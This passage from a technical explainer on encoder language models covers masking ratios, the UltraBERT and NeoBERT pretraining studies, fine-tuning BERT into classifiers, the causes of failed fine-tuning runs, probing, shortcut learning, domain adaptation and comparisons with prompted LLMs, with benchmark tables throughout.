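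(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

The score depends on the distance n − m between the two tokens, not on their positions in the document. Each pair of entries has its own θ, so fast-turning pairs capture small distances and slow-turning pairs capture large ones. The formula does not limit inputs to 512 tokens. Le Breton and colleagues trained a version of their NeoBERT encoder on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens and found that it still predicted hidden words well in texts of almost 3,000.

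The second technique reduces the computation needed for long inputs. Full (global) attention over 8,192 tokens requires about 67 million scores for each attention head in each layer. ModernBERT uses it only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it, which requires about one million scores per head. Information from distant parts of a document can still reach every token through the global layers.

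ModernBERT also skips padding, the empty tokens usually added to make all texts in a batch equally long. On inputs of exactly 512 tokens, BERT-base processes 180,000 tokens a second and ModernBERT-base processes 148,000. On inputs of mixed length averaging 256 tokens, BERT-base slows to 90,000, while ModernBERT-base still processes 147,000.

ModernBERT was pretrained on two trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, more than forty times what BERT processed. The first 1.7 trillion came in inputs of 1,024 tokens and the last 300 billion in inputs of 8,192. ModernBERT-base scored 88.4 on GLUE, making it the first encoder trained with MLM to beat DeBERTa-v3-base. The large version scored 90.4, a point below DeBERTa-v3-large.

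ModernBERT's scores do not show how much each change contributed. To test this more directly, Le Breton and colleagues started with a network much like BERT-base and fully pretrained a new model after each modification. The final model, NeoBERT, has 250 million weights in 28 layers and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | GLUE |
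|---|---|
| Network similar to BERT-base, without next sentence prediction | 79.2 |
| Rotary positions, newer activation function and normalisation | 81.1 |
| Web text in place of books and Wikipedia | 84.0 |
| Newer optimiser and learning-rate schedule | 83.5 |
| 20% of tokens hidden instead of 15%, always with [MASK] | 82.9 |
| 250 million weights instead of 120 million | 85.3 |
| 28 narrower layers instead of 16 wide ones | 86.0 |
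| 16 times as many training tokens, inputs of up to 4,096 | 87.3 |
| Wider search for fine-tuning settings | 89.0 |

Switching to web text added 2.9 points, more than any other change to pretraining, although the number of training tokens stayed at about 131 billion. The encoder saw varied text instead of repeated passes over a small corpus. Sixteen times as much training, combined with longer inputs and bigger batches, then added only 1.3 points. The change in the last row added 1.7 points without altering the pretrained encoder. Differences of a point or so between GLUE scores from different papers may therefore reflect how hard each team searched for fine-tuning settings.

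Le Breton and colleagues also tried and dropped two changes. A tokenizer from Meta's LLaMA models lowered the score by 1.8 points. Packing several texts into one input, with attention allowed between them, lowered it by 2.4.

### How many tokens to hide

Raising the masking ratio from 15% to 50% in an input of 512 tokens more than triples the number of predictions the encoder learns from, to 256, but leaves it only 256 tokens of context. With a higher ratio, the encoder therefore trains faster, but on a harder and less natural task.

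For several years the evidence favoured masking more than 15% of tokens. Le Breton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wettig and colleagues that found the best ratio was 20% for base-sized models and 40% for large ones. Warner and colleagues chose 30% for ModernBERT based on the same study. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), on a family of Icelandic encoders, still uses 30% for most of training and 15% only in the final phase. In Le Breton and colleagues' own test, moving to 20% lowered performance by 0.6 points, but they kept it, hoping it would help larger models trained for longer.

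Park and colleagues tested that hope and found the reverse. They pretrained encoders of 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion weights at ratios from 3% to 50%. A low ratio learns more slowly, so they gave it more text: one trillion tokens at 30% and 50%, two trillion at 15%, and five trillion at 3% and 6%. According to their own measurements, each model had stopped improving by then. These are results for the smallest size:

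| Benchmark | 6% hidden | 15% hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (classification) | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR (retrieval) | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

As the masking ratio rises, classification gets steadily worse and retrieval steadily better. The larger models follow the same pattern. At 1.3 billion weights, moving from 15% to 50% lowers GLUE from 91.8 to 90.7 and raises BEIR from 47.4 to 48.3. Park and colleagues attribute the disagreement with earlier work to the amount of training. Studies such as Wettig and colleagues' used between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and a short run favours the ratio at which the model learns fastest. Le Breton and colleagues' drop of 0.6 points, at 131 billion tokens, does not fit this explanation well, but they changed the 80/10/10 rule in the same step.

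It is less clear why heavy masking helps retrieval. Park and colleagues found that the effective rank of the encoders' text vectors, roughly the number of dimensions the vectors use, grows with the masking ratio. They then trained a model with 6% masking and an extra loss term that spreads the vectors out. Its BEIR score improved, but by less than with 50% masking, and its GLUE score fell. Spreading the vectors out is therefore at most part of the explanation.

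Faster learning, the usual explanation for RTD's strength at classification, should stop mattering once both methods have trained to their limit. In the same experiments, Park and colleagues compared the two with equal shares of altered tokens and left out CoLA. RTD still did better, most clearly near 15%, and the gap shrank towards 3% and towards 50%. They suggest that a plausible wrong word damages the context less than [MASK] does. With very few altered tokens the difference hardly matters, and with very many the generator has too little context to produce plausible words. A developer who wants a classifier can therefore use MLM with about 5% of tokens masked and get most of the benefit of RTD without the damage to retrieval.

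### When more training stops helping

Park and colleagues also trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights on 8.8 trillion tokens, masking 30% of tokens, and fine-tuned checkpoints saved during training. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 stopped rising after one to two trillion tokens, and BEIR scores barely changed after the first measurement at 275 billion tokens. The loss kept falling throughout on both training text and unseen text.

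This seems to conflict with Devlin and colleagues' comparison of three BERT sizes, in which lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on MNLI. But a larger network can improve both perplexity and accuracy. When Park and colleagues held size fixed and varied only the length of training, lower loss no longer went with higher accuracy. Across sizes, the two still go together in their data. At a masking ratio of 15%, their three encoders score 88.9, 90.2 and 91.8 on GLUE, in order of size.

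Liu and colleagues had already seen a weak version of this in 2019, when they trained BERT-base with three batch sizes for the same number of passes over the text. The best setting lowered perplexity from 3.99 to 3.68 and raised MNLI accuracy by half a point. Another lowered perplexity to 3.77 but left accuracy about the same.

Causal language models do not seem to have the same ceiling. Park and colleagues trained their largest encoder and SmolLM2, a causal model with 1.7 billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions, then compared them on six benchmarks in that format. The encoder's accuracy levelled off with more pretraining, while the causal model's kept rising.

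### UltraBERT's two masking ratios

Simple ways of training one encoder on both high and low masking ratios do not work well, though classification and retrieval seem to benefit from opposite ratios. Park and colleagues lowered the ratio from 50% to 6% during training, which gave 88.8 on GLUE and 43.9 on BEIR. The GLUE score was lower than with a constant 6%. Drawing a random ratio between 5% and 50% for each sequence gave almost the same result as a constant 30%, which is close to the average of the range.

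This second finding is relevant to masked diffusion, a recent variant of MLM that draws the masking ratio at random instead of fixing it. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) uses it to pretrain an encoder that reads text and images together. Lac and Wu built the model mainly to search scanned documents, so it doesn't show whether random ratios help text classifiers.

Park and colleagues looked for the source of the conflict in the weights. Encoders trained at masking rates of 6% and 50% had nearly identical input embeddings but very different output layers. The team based its design, UltraBERT, on this finding.

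1. Each batch contains sequences with 5% of tokens hidden and sequences with 50% hidden, in a ratio of four to one. The 5% sequences are more numerous because each supplies fewer predictions.
2. All sequences pass through the same encoder.
3. The 5% sequences then go through one output layer and the 50% sequences through another, and each layer learns only from its own group.

With one shared output layer, an encoder of 150 million weights trained on this mixture scored 88.9 on GLUE and 44.7 on BEIR. With two separate output layers it scored 89.4 and 45.1, about the same as the best single-ratio model for each task. The half-point gain on GLUE is small but probably real, because when Park and colleagues repeated another team's GLUE evaluation with their own procedure, the average came within 0.2 points of the published one.

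The released models also learn from a larger one. Park and colleagues trained an encoder of 1.3 billion weights, then removed its least active parts to get models of 380 million and 150 million. During further training, each smaller model learns to match the large model's predictions, which is called distillation. They apply it only to the 5% sequences, because at 50% it lowered the BEIR score of a 380-million-weight encoder from 47.2 to 46.5. At 15% it raised the GLUE score from 90.2 to 90.8. The finished 150-million-weight model scores 89.5 on GLUE and 45.2 on BEIR, only 0.1 better on each than the version trained from scratch.

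The larger UltraBERT scores 91.0 on GLUE and 47.7 on BEIR and accepts inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In the table, DeBERTa-v3's retrieval score comes from a similar test by Warner and colleagues, and the other retrieval scores come from Park and colleagues' test. The weight counts exclude the output layer.

| Encoder | Released | Weights | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | 334 million | 85.2 | 38.6 |
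| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 355 million | 88.9 | 42.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 2021 | 434 million | 91.4 | 25.6 |
| ModernBERT-large | 2024 | 395 million | 90.4 | 45.2 |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 222 million | 89.0 | 42.9 |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 380 million | 91.0 | 47.7 |

DeBERTa-v3-large has a higher GLUE average than UltraBERT, which Park and colleagues describe as the state of the art on both benchmarks. Their main comparison leaves out encoders trained with RTD, such as DeBERTa-v3-large. DeBERTa-v3-large's lead comes entirely from CoLA, where it scores 75.3 and UltraBERT scores 71.2. Averaged over the other seven tasks, UltraBERT is ahead by about 0.1 points, which is a tie, though DeBERTa-v3-large leads on MNLI with 91.9% against 91.3%. The 2021 encoder therefore remains competitive for plain classification of short texts, while UltraBERT is much better at retrieval and accepts much longer inputs.

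### A detour through causal training

Another recent change is in how existing encoders are pretrained further. A hospital that wants to sort clinical reports may continue pretraining a general encoder on medical text before fine-tuning it, usually with more MLM. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, published in May 2026, Touchent and de la Clergerie first switch the encoder to next-word prediction with left-to-right attention. They then restore two-way attention and return to MLM for a tenth as long. The network's architecture doesn't change, and all the weights carry over.

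They tested this with French and English encoders built like ModernBERT, on biomedical text. The smaller French model was trained on 10 billion tokens in the causal phase, then one billion in the return to MLM. A control model got the same amount of training, all of it MLM. The average F1 score on eight French medical tasks was 56.7 before any extra training, 58.9 after MLM alone and 61.6 after the causal phase and return to MLM. The model with the causal phase did better on all eight tasks. For the larger French model the scores were 63.0 and 64.2. In English the gain was only 0.3 to 0.8 points, probably because ModernBERT's training data already included a good deal of scientific literature.

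The final encoder never predicts a next word, but it still benefits from the causal phase. Touchent and de la Clergerie traced this benefit to the lowest layers. It disappeared when they froze the first eight of the 22 layers during the causal phase, but remained when they froze seven layers in the middle. Next-word prediction gives a training signal at every position, and they argue that this changes the lower layers in ways that later MLM training preserves. The advantage also appeared when they inserted a medical fact into a long document and tested whether its presence could be detected from the [CLS] vector. The model trained with the causal phase was right 62.2% of the time and the control 51.6%.

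All this evidence comes from one field of text and one architecture. Other attempts to switch objectives have failed. Ettin is a set of encoders and causal models trained on identical data. Training each kind further on the other's objective, for up to 50 billion tokens, did not close the gap between them.

Developers are nevertheless applying the idea more widely. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder pretrained from scratch, first with next-word prediction and then with MLM. All earlier Turkish encoders had used MLM alone. The company Liquid AI converted causal models into encoders. The larger one has 355 million weights and scores 47.3 on BEIR, just below UltraBERT, but its GLUE score of 89.2 is almost two points below UltraBERT's.

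### A newer encoder trained with replaced tokens

In November 2026, a month after UltraBERT, Shtopko and colleagues released two small encoders that return to RTD, aiming to fix its weakness at retrieval. The obvious fix, adding MLM to the discriminator, would create a conflict at each replaced position, because RTD trains the vector there to mark the token as wrong, while MLM trains it to identify the original token.

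This method picks a random window of 3 to 12 tokens around each token, and a small extra network predicts the original token from only the vectors at the two ends of the window, never from the token's own vector. Each vector in the last layer therefore has to carry information about its neighbours. The total loss is L = L_RTD + 0.003 L_win, where L_win is the cross-entropy of these predictions. Raising the weight above 0.003 improved retrieval and related tasks but lowered GLUE scores, so the trade-off between them remains.

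They also train the generator first and then freeze it, which lets them control how hard the replacements are to spot. Early in training, the replacements are fairly unlikely words, which are easy to spot. Later, they are mostly the words to which the generator gives the highest probability.

The English model, EdgeCoder-31M, has 31 million weights and was trained on about a trillion tokens. It scores 86.0 on GLUE, higher than BERT-base, which has more than three times as many weights, and higher than an Ettin encoder of the same size, which scores 83.5. Most of the lead over Ettin comes from CoLA and RTE, and the lead on the other six GLUE tasks averages 0.6 points. On retrieval, EdgeCoder-31M scores 38.6 and the Ettin model 39.7, so the collapse seen in DeBERTa-v3 does not occur. Shtopko and colleagues did not have the budget to train the same discriminator without the window loss, so the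 evidence that this loss prevented the collapse is indirect.

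## Fine-tuning an encoder into a text classifier

A pretrained encoder outputs vectors and, through its last layer, probabilities for masked words. To turn it into a classifier, a developer replaces the word-prediction layer with a much smaller layer that has one output per label, then continues training all the weights on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues used this procedure for every GLUE task.

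### The classification layer

One training step on one example runs as follows.

1. The program puts [CLS] at the start of the text and a separator at the end. If the task compares two texts, both go into the same input, so the words of one can attend to the words of the other in every layer.
2. The encoder processes the input, and the program keeps the final vector at [CLS], which Devlin and colleagues call C. In BERT-base it has 768 entries.
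3. The program multiplies C by a new matrix W, which has one row for each label. The dot product of a row with C is that label's logit.
4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities: p = softmax(WC).
5. The program computes the cross-entropy loss from the probability of the correct label.
6. It works out how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight, in W and in the encoder, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

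Suppose C has only two entries, and a film review labelled "negative" produces C = (2, −1). W starts with random numbers, here (0.1, 0.3) in the row for "negative" and (0.2, −0.1) in the row for "positive".

| Label | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Row after one step | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.35 | (0.23, 0.24) | 0.22 | 0.51 |
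| Positive | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.65 | (0.07, −0.04) | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The loss before the step is −ln 0.354, or 1.04. The gradient for each row of W is (p − y)C, where p is the label's probability and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. For "negative" this gives (0.354 − 1) × (2, −1), or about (−1.29, 0.65). The gradient for "positive" has the same numbers with opposite signs. Subtracting a tenth of each gradient from its row reduces the loss to 0.67.

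The program also uses this error to train the encoder. The gradient for C is the sum of the two original rows, each multiplied by its p − y, which comes to (0.06, −0.26). The program passes this gradient back through the layers and adjusts the encoder's weights so that the second entry of C will be larger the next time it processes this review.

With two labels, W has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. BERT-base has 110 million, so about 0.0014% of the classifier's weights start out random. To label individual words, for example to mark names, developers apply the same kind of layer to each token's vector instead of to C.

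Devlin and colleagues recommend batches of 16 or 32 examples, two to four passes over the data, and a learning rate (which scales each weight update) between 0.00002 and 0.00005. These rates are two to five times smaller than the one they used in pretraining, so the pretrained weights change only gradually. They suggest trying every combination and keeping the model that does best on the development set, which is feasible because each run is short. Results on datasets with more than 100,000 examples depended much less on these choices than results on small ones.

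### BERT's results on GLUE

The table gives scores on GLUE's hidden test sets, with tasks ordered from the largest training set to the smallest. The first four tasks have at least 67,000 training examples each, and the last four have 8,500 or fewer.

| Task | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| QQP (same question?) | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI (does this answer the question?) | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
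| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

BERT-base beats GPT by 0.9 to 3.1 points on the four large tasks and by 5.8 to 10.4 points on the four small ones. Part of the lead may come from tuning, since Devlin and colleagues chose a learning rate for each task, while GPT was fine-tuned with the same one throughout. They also write that BERT-large improves on BERT-base especially where training data is scarce. It gained 8.4 points on CoLA and 3.7 on RTE, but less than a point on MRPC and STS-B, which are also small.

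### Why a few thousand labels are enough

RTE has only 2,500 sentence pairs, far too few for a network to learn English from. Pretraining has already given the encoder vectors that reflect words in context, so during fine-tuning it only has to learn which features of a sentence pair go with which label. A network with many more weights than training examples would normally risk memorising them, but on MRPC, which has about 3,600 training pairs, accuracy rose with model size. Averaged over five runs, it was 79.8% for a three-layer BERT, 86.7% for BERT-base and 87.8% for BERT-large.

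Fine-tuning leaves much of the pretrained network usable for predicting masked words. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE and then restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time, starting from the top. After they had restored about 10 of the 24 layers, the model could predict masked words as well as it had before fine-tuning. *BERTnesia* (2021) cites earlier work that similarly found that the last layers of a fine-tuned BERT contain the most task-specific information.

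In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities*, Alam and Riloff (2026) fine-tuned BERT, two other encoders and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on about 100 examples per label. They sorted 5,400 little-known companies into 27 industries, training on 2,700 of them, and healthcare providers into 17 specialties, training on 1,700. The input was text about each company or provider from web searches and language models. The best system reached an F1 score, averaged over the labels, of 82.3 for industries and 72.9 for specialties.

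Some tasks need few labels even without pretraining. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested simple classifiers that count short strings of letters on texts in African languages. For sorting news by topic, 100 labels gave on average 72% of the full training set's score, and 400 labels gave 90%. Classifying sentiment in social media posts took about ten times as many labels, and in all but one language the scores were still rising when all the labels had been used. Pretraining probably saves more labels on sentiment, because sentiment depends more on how words combine, while individual words usually indicate the topic.

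### Freezing the encoder

A developer can also leave the encoder's weights unchanged and train only a new network on its output vectors. The encoder then processes each text only once, and trying different small networks on the saved vectors takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on the name-labelling task, using BERT-base. In the frozen version, they fed the vectors to a new two-layer LSTM.

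| Input to the new network | F1 on the development set |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder, for comparison | 96.4 |
| Last four layers, side by side | 96.1 |
| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
| Token embeddings only, before any attention | 91.0 |

The frozen encoder came within 0.3 points of the fine-tuned one on a task that uses a vector for each word, and pretraining shapes those vectors directly. The result is weak evidence about classifying whole texts, because the [CLS] vector doesn't summarise a text well until fine-tuning.

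Freezing the encoder is also useful for comparing encoders, because full fine-tuning can hide differences between them. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compared French encoders pretrained on deliberately varied text with others pretrained on a random sample. After full fine-tuning, neither kind was clearly better. When only the new layer was trained, the encoders pretrained on varied text did better with the smallest pretraining sets, but not with the largest.

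### Why some fine-tuning runs fail

Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets. So they ran the fine-tuning several times, each with a different order of examples and different random starting values for W, and kept the run that did best on the development set.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting values of W. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.3 points on SST-2 but about 6 points on MRPC, 7 on RTE and 10 on CoLA. On the three small tasks, some runs produced a classifier little better than one that always gives the most common label. The two random choices affected the scores about equally.

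The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers with the same model. Some of that gain is luck, because the validation set has only 277 pairs and Dodge and colleagues chose the best run by its score on those same pairs. They also found that bad runs often do poorly early in training, so a developer can stop them and use the time for other runs.

Mosbach and colleagues showed that the number of training steps affects whether fine-tuning fails more than the size of the dataset does. They fine-tuned BERT-large on random samples of 1,000 examples from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI, with 25 runs on each. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than with the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would take, only one run failed across the three tasks. The scores were still lower than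 with the full datasets, so more labels help accuracy.

In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers were close to zero. Only the top layers changed, and the loss stayed near 0.69, no better than a fifty-fifty guess. Mosbach and colleagues trace much of this to a detail of Adam, the optimiser that BERT uses. Adam sets each weight's step from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so Adam normally includes a correction, which multiplies the learning rate at step t by

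√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This factor is 0.32 at the first step, about 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's fine-tuning procedure omits the correction, so its updates around the tenth step are more than six times as large as they would be with it. RTE has 2,491 training pairs, so three passes in batches of 16 take 468 steps, and the correction matters throughout the run.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares their results with those from the usual settings, over 25 runs of BERT-large.

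| Task | Usual settings: average (standard deviation) | Usual settings: best run | Corrected, 20 passes: average (standard deviation) | Corrected, 20 passes: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

Always predicting the more common label scores 53% on RTE, and the average run with the usual settings scored lower than that. The change mainly prevents failed runs, and the best runs improve only slightly on MRPC and CoLA. The remaining variation arises late in training, when runs with nearly the same training loss differ in accuracy on new examples. Training longer did no harm, even after the loss had fallen to 0.00001.

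*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also identifies the missing correction and the fixed number of passes as causes. It adds a third cause, that the top pretrained layers are a poor starting point for a new task, and finds that resetting some of the pretrained weights to random values reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning.

BERT-base did not show this instability in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, but the problem persists in newer encoders. *Avey-B* (2026), which introduces an encoder of that name, fine-tuned each of several models ten times per task. RoBERTa's results varied least among models of about BERT-base's size, and ModernBERT's varied a lot on several tasks. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same data had an average accuracy of 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, and one run on another dataset identified none of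 the positive examples.

This makes it hard to choose between encoders by testing each once. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared BERT with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, using 3,000 training texts. It used a separate set of 600,000 reviews to establish which was better. A single split of the data into training and test texts gave the correct ranking in 24% of trials, counting ties as failures. Averaging over 20 splits raised this to 56%.

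### Grammar and facts in the pretrained weights

Researchers use probing to study what an encoder has learned from masked pretraining. They freeze the encoder and train a small classifier to predict a property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from the encoder's vectors. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain that information.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises a study by Jawahar and colleagues that used ten such probes on BERT-base. The lower layers were best for surface features such as sentence length, the middle layers for syntactic features such as parse tree depth, and the upper layers for meaning. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) describes several other studies that located syntax mainly in the middle layers. In one, Hewitt and Manning reconstructed whole syntax trees from the vectors.

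These results may overstate how much grammar BERT has learned. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) argues that the probes mix syntax with meaning. A probe can identify the subject of "the chef cooked the soup" just from the fact that chefs cook and soups don't. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of this research, reports that BERT also handles negation badly and is insensitive to malformed input, probably because it doesn't need its knowledge of syntax to solve its tasks.

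Researchers can test a model's factual knowledge by using its word-prediction layer directly. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues wrote fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Adolphe Adam died in [MASK]" and counted how often the model's first choice was right. On 34,000 facts from Wikidata, BERT-large was right 32.3% of the time and BERT-base 31.1%. A method that always gave the most frequent answer for each type of question scored 22.0%. BERT-large did much better on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital (74.5%), than on relations where many subjects share an answer (34.2%) or where one subject can have several (24.3%).

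Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned only which names appear together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tests this by negating the statements or putting a misleading word in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". BERT often gives the same answer with and without the negation, and the misleading word easily changes its answer.

A better encoder for classification doesn't necessarily recall more facts. In a similar test in *CoLAKE* (2020), RoBERTa-base scored 24.7% on the Wikidata facts and BERT-base scored 32.5%, although RoBERTa does better on GLUE.

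### Shortcuts in the training data

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the classifier will use the right information, even when the vectors contain it. Training favours any feature that separates the labels, including features unrelated to the task. In standard inference datasets, for example, "not" often appears in pairs labelled "contradiction", so a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word as a sign of contradiction.

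*UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes the artefacts in a dataset from those a classifier relies on. A dataset has an artefact if the presence of some feature changes the probability of a label, so that P(label | feature) ≠ P(label). A classifier may rely on only some of the artefacts in its training data, so showing that it uses a particular one requires testing the model itself.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built such a test for natural language inference. They suspected that classifiers assume a premise entails any hypothesis made of the same words. This assumption is correct for the premise "the judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "the actor paid the judge", but wrong for "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge". In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the assumption and only 261 contradict it.

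McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which the rule labels incorrectly. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored about 84% on MNLI's test set. On the new pairs, it was almost always right when the rule was right, but it scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, where guessing would score 50%. The new pairs are also harder for people than MNLI's, but the 95 crowdworkers who tried some of them were about equally accurate on both kinds (75% and 77%), so they don't seem to have used the rule.

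Earlier work had shown that the same BERT model can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore mainly blame the training data, which gave the classifier little reason to use this distinction. When they added 30,000 similar pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT did very well on the test without losing accuracy on MNLI.

The repair was less complete when they left some types of sentence out of the added examples. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, probably because the added examples included many passives that do not entail the hypothesis.

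Adding counterexamples works only if the developer knows what the shortcut is. Invariant risk minimisation tries to remove this requirement by training on data from several sources and penalising the classifier for relying on features whose link to the label changes between sources. If a dialect word goes with complaints in 90% of cases on one website and 60% on another, the penalty discourages the classifier from relying on that word. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found that the method rejected the shortcuts in all the settings they tested, even with noisy labels and little difference between sources. But a developer has to set the strength of the penalty carefully when the feature carries real meaning.

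### Further pretraining on text from the target domain

A developer with few labels often has plenty of unlabelled text from the same field and can continue masked pretraining on it, as Touchent and de la Clergerie did with medical text. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tried this with RoBERTa-base on eight classification tasks in four fields: biomedicine, computer science, news and product or film reviews. One version used billions of words from the field. Another, which took much less computation, used only the task's own training texts, without the labels, and went through them 100 times with new masks each time. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs for the four tasks with the fewest labels.

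| Task | Labels | RoBERTa | + text from the field | + the task's own texts | + both | + text from an unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between chemicals and proteins | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Partisan or neutral news | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |

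Using both kinds of text raised the score by 2.5 to 12.6 points on these tasks. On the four tasks with at least 18,000 labels, the gain was 3.6 points for predicting whether readers find a review helpful and 0.6 or 0.7 points for the other three. The news result is uncertain because its test set has only 65 articles, so a single article can change the score by about 1.5 points. Text from an unrelated field usually lowered the score, so the gain doesn't come simply from training longer.

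In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach (2026) continued ModernBERT's masked pretraining on all US court opinions. This improved its results on every dataset connected to those opinions, by about as much as in the early work on BERT-like models, even though ModernBERT had already learned from far more text than RoBERTa. A model pretrained from scratch on the court opinions did worse than one that continued from ModernBERT's checkpoint.

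The choice of tokens to mask can also matter. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports that an encoder trained with masking concentrated on medical vocabulary predicted 63.3% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 48.8% under uniform masking. These figures measure word prediction, and classification may not improve by a similar amount. *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents* (2026) makes the same point about its own encoder, so it also tests the encoder on extracting passages from legal texts.

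## Encoder classifiers compared with large language models

A developer can also classify text without fine-tuning by prompting a large language model (LLM), a causal model with billions of weights and further training to follow instructions. The prompt includes the text and lists the possible labels, and the model can then assign one. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting if the prompt also contains labelled examples. Whether it beats a fine-tuned encoder depends on the task, the number of labels and the budget.

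### How encoders became the default

BERT made it routine to build a text classifier, because developers could reuse one free checkpoint for every task. Each classifier ran on the developer's own machines and gave a probability for every label in a single pass through the network. Interest later moved to causal models because they write text well. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) note in *Seq vs Seq* that few new encoders appeared after that, and many people who needed a classifier kept using models from 2019.

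Encoders were still widely downloaded in the mid-2020s. In December 2024 BERT was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, with more than 68 million downloads a month. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), the post that announced ModernBERT, reports over a billion downloads a month for all encoders and 397 million for causal models. Weller and colleagues give 90 million for BERT-base alone in March 2025. These figures overstate the number of users, since an automated system may download the same file many times. They also leave out every LLM that people use through a company's website or paid interface, so they can't show which kind of model classifies more text.

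### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

*Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that need fairly little compute, using six datasets with two labels each.

1. They fine-tuned four encoders of 100 to 125 million weights (BERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE and ELECTRA) on 70% of each dataset. They used 15% to pick the best checkpoint and 15% as the test.
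2. They ran each text through an LLM, took the vector from a layer about three-quarters of the way up, and trained a small classifier (a probe) on these vectors. The LLM's own weights did not change.
3. They asked an LLM for the label directly, without examples.

The LLMs were Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) for Chinese texts and Llama 3 (8 billion) for English texts. For the hate-speech data, Zhang and colleagues also quote an earlier study's results for GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. The table gives F1 scores for the best encoder and the better of two probes.

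| Dataset | Fine-tuned encoder | Probe on an LLM | Prompted LLM, 7–8 billion weights | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.4 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| The same posts, some words as emoji | 84.9 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| The same posts, some words as sound-alikes | 84.7 | 76.4 | 59.3 | 74.1 |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.4 | 81.7 | – |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 | – |
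| True or false statements | 75.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | – |

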